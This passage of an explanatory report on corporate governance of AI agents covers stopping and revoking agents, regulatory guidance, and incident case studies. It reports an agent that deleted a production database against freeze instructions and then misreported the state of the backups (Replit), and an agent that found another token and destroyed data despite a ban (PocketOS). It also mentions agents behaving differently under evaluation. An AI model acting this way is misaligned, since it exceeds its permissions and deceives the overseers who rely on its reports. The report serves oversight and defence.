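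With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the agent teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from its model's capability or from tests of single agents.

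In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice harm to patients or try to fix it. Each coder tended to keep to its own part. The gap averaged 24 points across all the models and fell to four once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. This explanation fit the news task less well.

| Arrangement | Additional sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
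|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 percentage points, which may be chance |
| Document stating the system's safety requirements | 15 points |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points |

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Nor did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety. These results are a reason to be cautious about the Australian Signals Directorate's suggestion that several agents approve actions of moderate risk. If a company uses a team of agents, it should assign one to test the finished work and tell that agent what it must check.

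The safety lead could edit any file, which conflicts with keeping each agent's permissions narrow. A company might instead let the lead block a release without editing the code, but Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this. They used only Claude models and had an AI model label the agents' behaviour.

### Why stopping an agent takes two operations

When someone stops a task, the harness stops running the model and sends no more tool requests, but this doesn't necessarily invalidate the task's tokens. A payment system may accept a token after checking only its signature and expiry time, without checking with the harness that the task is still running. A sub-agent or thief with a copy can then keep using the token until it expires or someone revokes it.

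Revoking an agent's token makes other systems reject new requests that use it, once the revocation reaches them. It usually doesn't stop work they have already accepted. Suppose a support agent submits a batch of 6,200 emails and the security team revokes its token five seconds later. The mail server checked the token when it accepted the batch, so it will keep sending unless someone cancels the batch on that server.

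OpenAI recommends a response plan with four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Revoking access is part of the first two.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with the coding platform Replit. On 18 July 2025, he wrote in a post quoted by SFist (2025) that Replit's agent had deleted his company's entire database during a code freeze. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

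Before the deletion, Lemkin had tried to impose a freeze on changes by the agent, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, and Replit had no way to enforce it. A real stop control would have ended the agent's task or blocked changes to the database.

Revoking the agent's access to live data would have stopped even its harmless work on the app, because development and production shared one database. To contain the damage, a company in this position should block all further changes to the database and preserve the logs and earlier copies before anyone attempts a repair.

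The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. SaaStr says the false information nearly prevented the recovery. Responders should therefore check the documentation and backups themselves, even if the agent's answer sounds certain.

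They also need to know what else a rollback will change. Replit says its checkpoints include the code, project files, conversation and connected databases, so returning to one can remove good work along with the damage.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and production. The agent would be restricted to the development database by default. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation and introduced a mode for planning without changing code. SaaStr thought separate databases would have prevented the loss, but that a true code freeze was still impossible to enforce.

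The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". That explains little, since the same model had just given a false account of the backups. The shared database and the unenforced freeze are causes that engineers could confirm and fix.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that an agent in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

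The agent found another token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The token was long-lived and gave access to the whole account, according to Railway's write-up of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately.

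In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that a single request had deleted the database and its volume-level backups. Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and now also delays deleting backups.

Nobody could have stopped the agent between its request and the deletion. Ending its task afterwards would not have disabled the token, which any other program on the machine could still have used. An approval request might not have helped either. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a reviewer would have needed to be told that it held the production database and would be deleted immediately.

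The incident also suggests that it is usually better to end an agent's task first and revoke its access immediately afterwards, or to do both at once. When one credential didn't work, this agent found another that did. An agent may do the same if a company revokes its token while it is still running. If data is already leaving the company, responders should start with whichever step they can complete sooner.

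In both incidents, an agent doing development work could reach live data, and its instructions didn't prevent the deletion. Both companies recovered their data, but companies that permanently lost data may be less willing to publish an account, so these two recoveries are weak evidence of the usual outcome.

OpenAI recommends that companies practise their incident response before giving agents broad autonomy, including a drill in which an agent tries to transfer sensitive data. A company running this drill can time how long it takes to end the task and revoke the token, then check that a new request fails and that no queued job is still running. It should also restore a deleted test record from a backup. The drill may also reveal problems that would delay the response to a real incident, such as the person who can revoke the token being on holiday.

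## What governments and standards bodies ask of companies

A company that has found its agents, limited them and practised stopping them may still have to show an auditor or regulator that it has done enough. The official documents about agents are voluntary guidance, so the binding duties come from broader laws, mainly on personal data and high-risk AI systems, which contain little about agents.

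### Binding rules and advice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the other countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January. The current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May and has minor updates from 5 June. *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures.

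In the United States, NIST is working on sets of security controls for agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025. OpenAI's August 2026 guide still cites that edition.

Two European Union laws are binding. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, and the AI Act governs AI systems according to their risk. The table shows whether each of the six documents requires or recommends an inventory of agents and connections, control of self-modification, monitoring, and a way to stop an agent.

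| Document | Status | Inventory | Self-modification | Monitoring | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding now | A record of processing activities, not of agents | No specific rule | Security suited to the risk; breach reports | A regulator can ban the processing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No list of agents for private users | New assessment after a "substantial modification" | Users monitor the system and keep its logs | A way to halt the system; users suspend it if it presents a risk |
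| Five Eyes guidance | Advice | A registry, compared with the agents running | No changes to own privileges; rollback | All operations, in real time | Interruption during a task |
| Singapore's framework | Advice | A central catalogue of agents' identities and permissions | Review of changes according to risk | Continuous, with alerts | Halting or terminating the agent |
| NIST's agent overlays | In development | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet |
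| OWASP's list | Advice | No separate entry | Entries on memory poisoning and rogue agents | No separate entry | No separate entry |

Neither EU law requires a private company to list its agents, although a company can hardly meet its duties for an agent it doesn't know about. The advice on connections is narrower than the advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a registry of third-party components and a list of allowed tools, and IMDA recommends a list of trusted MCP servers. None of these would include an address that a model chose while working.

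Advice can become binding through a contract, for example if a bank requires its suppliers to follow Singapore's framework.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups.

| Group | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not only those of the person asking |
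| Design and configuration | The company makes insecure choices at set-up | It checks an agent's permissions only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents keep passing on an unclear task until the system runs short of resources, then accept each other's invented results |
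| Accountability | Nobody can trace a result to its cause | Several agents contribute to approving a payment, and their separate logs don't show which one made the mistake |

A single incident can involve several groups. In the PocketOS deletion, the token gave access to the whole account (privilege), the hosting provider's API deleted data without delay (design), and the agent looked for another credential when the first one failed (behaviour).

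The guidance covers all four measures in the comparison. In addition to the ban on agents changing their own privileges, the agencies recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, that operators compare an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline, and that developers provide a way to return to earlier behaviour. An agent could still save a harmful note without altering its code or its stated objective, so a company also needs to review what its agents store in memory.

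The agencies make more than a hundred recommendations without ranking them. A small company can carry out some of them, such as keeping a registry, but others, such as fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, may require a supplier to redesign its product. The guidance does indicate which recommendations are most relevant to developers, vendors and operators, so a company that only buys agents can start with the parts on deployment and operation and ask its suppliers about the rest.

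### Singapore's framework

IMDA asks companies to judge each use of an agent by how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Access to sensitive data and irreversible actions make a failure worse, while greater autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to outside systems make one more likely. The company then decides whether it can accept the risk that remains after its controls. IMDA sets no general limit on what agents may do.

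IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity and permissions from one central system, so that the company can notice anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. It also suggests matching the response to the severity of the problem. Staff can review minor alerts at a scheduled time, while a serious alert may require halting the agent until a person has reviewed the alert, and a catastrophic failure may require terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. If nobody who can approve an action is reachable, the system should refuse it by default.

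The advice on change is less suited to agents that modify themselves. IMDA recommends a review after events such as a model update, a tool modification or a drop in performance, but its examples don't include an agent writing to its own memory. IMDA also suggests lighter review for minor changes such as refinements to a prompt, but even a note as short as "second check not needed" could lead to a wrong payment.

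One of the framework's case studies shows how Dayos, which sells business automation, applied this advice. Dayos built an agent to handle the company's own IT requests and sorted those requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
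| 30% | Failed connections, changes to accounting categories | Diagnoses the problem; an engineer approves the fix |
| 10% | Production releases, security changes | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in the top row as fully reversible. The company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but it can't undo what someone read in the meantime. The user who makes a request also confirms it, so an attacker posing as an employee could confirm a password reset. A company copying this scheme should probably move access to sensitive systems down a row.

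When a supplier adds an agent to an existing product, the pharmaceutical company MSD confines it by default to the supplier's own platform, so that a new agent in a helpdesk product can't start reading the finance system. IMDA has also advised people to keep OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, off their main work devices and out of systems that handle sensitive data or payments.

The case studies are not independent evaluations, and some fit the framework poorly. Stability Solutions, for instance, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible, while the framework recommends giving agents only the information each task needs.

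### NIST's overlays and OWASP's list

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. An overlay, which NIST defines as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance, adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announces overlays for single agents and for groups of agents.

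NIST published the concept paper in August 2025. On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases. The only detailed text there was an annotated outline for predictive AI, a different kind of system. NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Companies may therefore find the same unfinished work under two names, COSAiS and COSIS.

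NIST also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its proposed project on agent identity is at an early stage too. A supplier that advertises compliance with "NIST's agent standard" should have to explain which document it means.

OWASP's ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The list is useful for checking whether a company has overlooked a kind of attack, but less useful as evidence of good governance, because a company could address all ten risks for its approved agents and still have unapproved ones it doesn't know about.

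### Personal data and unrecorded connections

The GDPR already applies whenever an agent handles personal data, even if nobody at the company knows about the agent. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* notes that the French, British and Spanish data protection regulators have commented on agentic AI.

Article 30 of the GDPR requires companies to keep a record of their processing activities, though some smaller organisations are exempt. Each entry includes the purpose, the kinds of people and data involved, the categories of recipient, and any transfers outside the EU. Because the entries describe activities rather than software, a company can comply without naming the AI agents it uses.

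Suppose the online shop in the returns-service example is in the EU. Its coding agent searched the support database and sent 340 customers' details to the model's provider. The shop's record probably has an entry for customer support, but fixing software is a different purpose. The entry may also omit AI providers. If it lists "IT service providers" as a category of recipient, that arguably covers the model's provider, so the entry can be accurate without revealing the connection.

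Customers can ask for more detail than that. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are generally entitled to know the actual recipients of their data. If the shop doesn't know about the agent's connection, its answer will be wrong.

A processor is an outside organisation that handles personal data on a company's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract that limits the processor to the company's documented instructions. If the shop has such a contract with the model's provider that covers customer data, it may only need to correct its record and check that it had a legal basis for the new use. If the developer used a personal account, there is probably no such contract. A processor also needs the company's authorisation to bring in another processor, which is why processors send notices like Salesloft's about its new chatbot suppliers.

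The "support-db" server in this example is a program on the developer's laptop, so it needs no separate contract. If another company hosted it, that company would probably be a processor too. When a recipient decides for itself how to use the data, the shop needs a legal basis for disclosing it, not only a processor contract.

A company can restrict agents that handle personal data to destinations whose operators it already has contracts with. It can't sign a contract in advance with the operator of an address that a model picks while running, so this restriction prevents the legal problem more reliably than updating the record afterwards.

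If the details reached someone with no right to them, the shop may have a personal data breach. It must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Breaking the rules on records or processor contracts can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### High-risk agents under the EU AI Act

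The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use them in their work. Most companies that run purchased agents are deployers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell systems there.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists the areas covered by Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. An agent that pays invoices or fixes code would usually fall outside these areas, while one that screens job applicants would usually be high-risk. Splitting the screening among several agents wouldn't avoid this, because the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026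 cover agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

A general office assistant is harder to classify. According to datalawgy's article *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents its system as suitable for almost anything can't escape the high-risk rules just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. But if the provider has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, a company that uses the assistant to rank applicants may change its intended purpose. The company could then take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. An employee could cause this by giving an approved agent a new kind of task.

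The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date when the rules for Annex III systems apply to 2 December 2027, from the 2 August 2026 date given in older guides. It set 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. One reason for the change, according to the amendments, is the late preparation of technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to deployers as well as providers. A weaker version of the duty on staff AI literacy already applies, under which companies must take measures to support the development of AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

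Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 of the 2024 Act requires a deployer to:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk;
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, to the extent that the deployer controls them;
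- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, for example with a stop button. For an agent, this should arguably include revoking its access, because its access tokens may still work after it stops.

The six-month period may conflict with deleting full prompts after a few weeks. If a recruitment agent's automatic logs include prompts, the company may have to keep them for longer, though data protection law can require otherwise. Separating prompts from the other logs when setting up the agent is easier than removing applicants' personal details from old logs. If the agent runs in a provider's cloud, the company may not control any logs, so it should ask the provider for access before buying.

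### When a self-modification counts as substantial

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if two conditions hold:

1. the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment; and
2. it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

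Under the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn isn't substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The table applies these rules to an invented recruitment agent.

| Change | Planned? | Affects compliance or purpose? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the weight of listed skills each month, within documented limits | Yes | Possibly | No |
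| Saves a note that a manager prefers short summaries | No | No | No |
| Starts ranking applicants by how quickly they reply | No | Probably, since it may disadvantage people with caring duties | Probably |
| Begins recommending which employees to dismiss | No | Yes | Yes |

A provider probably can't avoid reassessment by writing that its agent "may learn any useful skill", because it can hardly have determined a change in advance if it can't describe the change. It would have a stronger case if it documented limits, such as a list of the criteria the agent may adjust and the tests it must pass after each adjustment. Technical controls then have to keep the agent within those limits.

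Responsibility is less clear when an agent modifies itself while a customer is using it. A deployer that makes a substantial modification can take on the provider's duties, but it may only have left a learning feature switched on. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists planned guidelines on deployers' duties and on how the Act interacts with data protection law. Until the guidelines settle this, a deployer can ask the supplier to state in the contract which changes the assessment covers, and can disable any others.

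Self-modification also matters for older systems. If a company puts a high-risk agent into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if the agent's design changes significantly after that date. A recital in the 2024 Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". An agent could bring itself under the rules by rewriting its workflow, and without a change history the company might not know when that happened. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

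### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

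All six develop AI models. The measures announced so far place no duty on companies that only use their agents, such as a retailer or a bank. Such a company could still ask its supplier for the auditor's findings, which might cover controls that customers can't test. Minimum standards for the developers' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

### Whether agents should do only low-risk work

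The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this excludes an agent that reads customers' support cases, and probably one that pays invoices. The agencies' main reason is that nobody can yet test agents reliably. Agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and existing tests only partly capture real working conditions, which the agencies write can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until methods improve, they want companies to put reversibility and containment before efficiency.

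The rest of their guidance is less strict. It recommends several layers of approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. It also supports expanding agents' access and autonomy in phases, and its conclusion advises *beginning* with low-risk tasks. The limit therefore makes most sense as a starting point, but the agencies do not define "low-risk" or explain what evidence would justify going further.

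OpenAI would let companies give an agent more access as they gain evidence that its limits work, partly because overly strict controls can push staff towards tools with weaker governance. Before each increase, a company should document how the agent could fail or be misused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, followed a similar path, according to IMDA. In October 2025, it gave coding agents to its own staff for use on less critical systems, without MCP servers. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a way to connect to approved servers, and then began extending access to other agencies. This shows that a large organisation can widen access in steps, but IMDA gives no figures for incidents or blocked actions, so readers can't judge how safe the result was.

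The best reply to OpenAI is that a good record says little about rare disasters. If an agent completes n independent tasks without causing harm, the true rate of harm could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

After 1,000 tasks without a harmful action, the rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 in the next 10,000 tasks. A company would need about 300,000 tasks without one to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. This calculation holds only if future tasks resemble past ones, which they don't if an attacker tries something new.

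OpenAI's argument still holds against this objection when the evidence is about the limits on the agent rather than the agent itself. A company can test directly whether its payment system refuses a payment with no approved invoice, and the result doesn't depend on how well the agent has behaved. IMDA describes stronger limits of this kind at Terminal 3, a data privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. The head of human resources authorises each run and sets a ceiling for the total transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in protected hardware, which blocks any action outside the authorisation. The agent sees only reference numbers, so it has little opportunity to leak payroll data. A false expense claim within the limits could still go through, and Terminal 3, which sells this kind of technology, reports no error rates.

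Limiting agents to low-risk tasks can also leave them with dangerous access. Most people would have called the PocketOS agent's routine job low-risk, but the agent could reach a powerful token. The agencies warn against broad access too, and in that case following the warning would have helped more than limiting tasks.

There is a good case that a company needs no special rules for agents. The agencies want companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, and SP 800-53 already has controls for listing system components, reviewing configuration changes, monitoring systems and handling incidents. These controls correspond closely to the four measures compared here, and using them avoids creating a second set of procedures that staff don't have time for.

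But the agencies describe the relevant standards as immature and don't claim that existing frameworks are sufficient. IMDA adds that current access systems usually have fixed permissions and are built around a single user, while an agent may act for several people with different rights. An ordinary change-control process also wouldn't settle whether a note in an agent's memory counts as a configuration change. Companies still have to make these decisions themselves, and the existing framework is the right place to do it.

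The agencies' limit is a sensible default for any agent whose controls the company hasn't tested. A company can reasonably go beyond it one action at a time, if a system outside the agent enforces the new limit and the company could recover from a mistake. An invoice agent could then pay approved invoices to known suppliers. A support agent with access to every customer's case would not qualify, because the company can't undo a disclosure. Operators of critical infrastructure and defence systems, where a mistake could endanger lives, have good reason to follow the advice literally.
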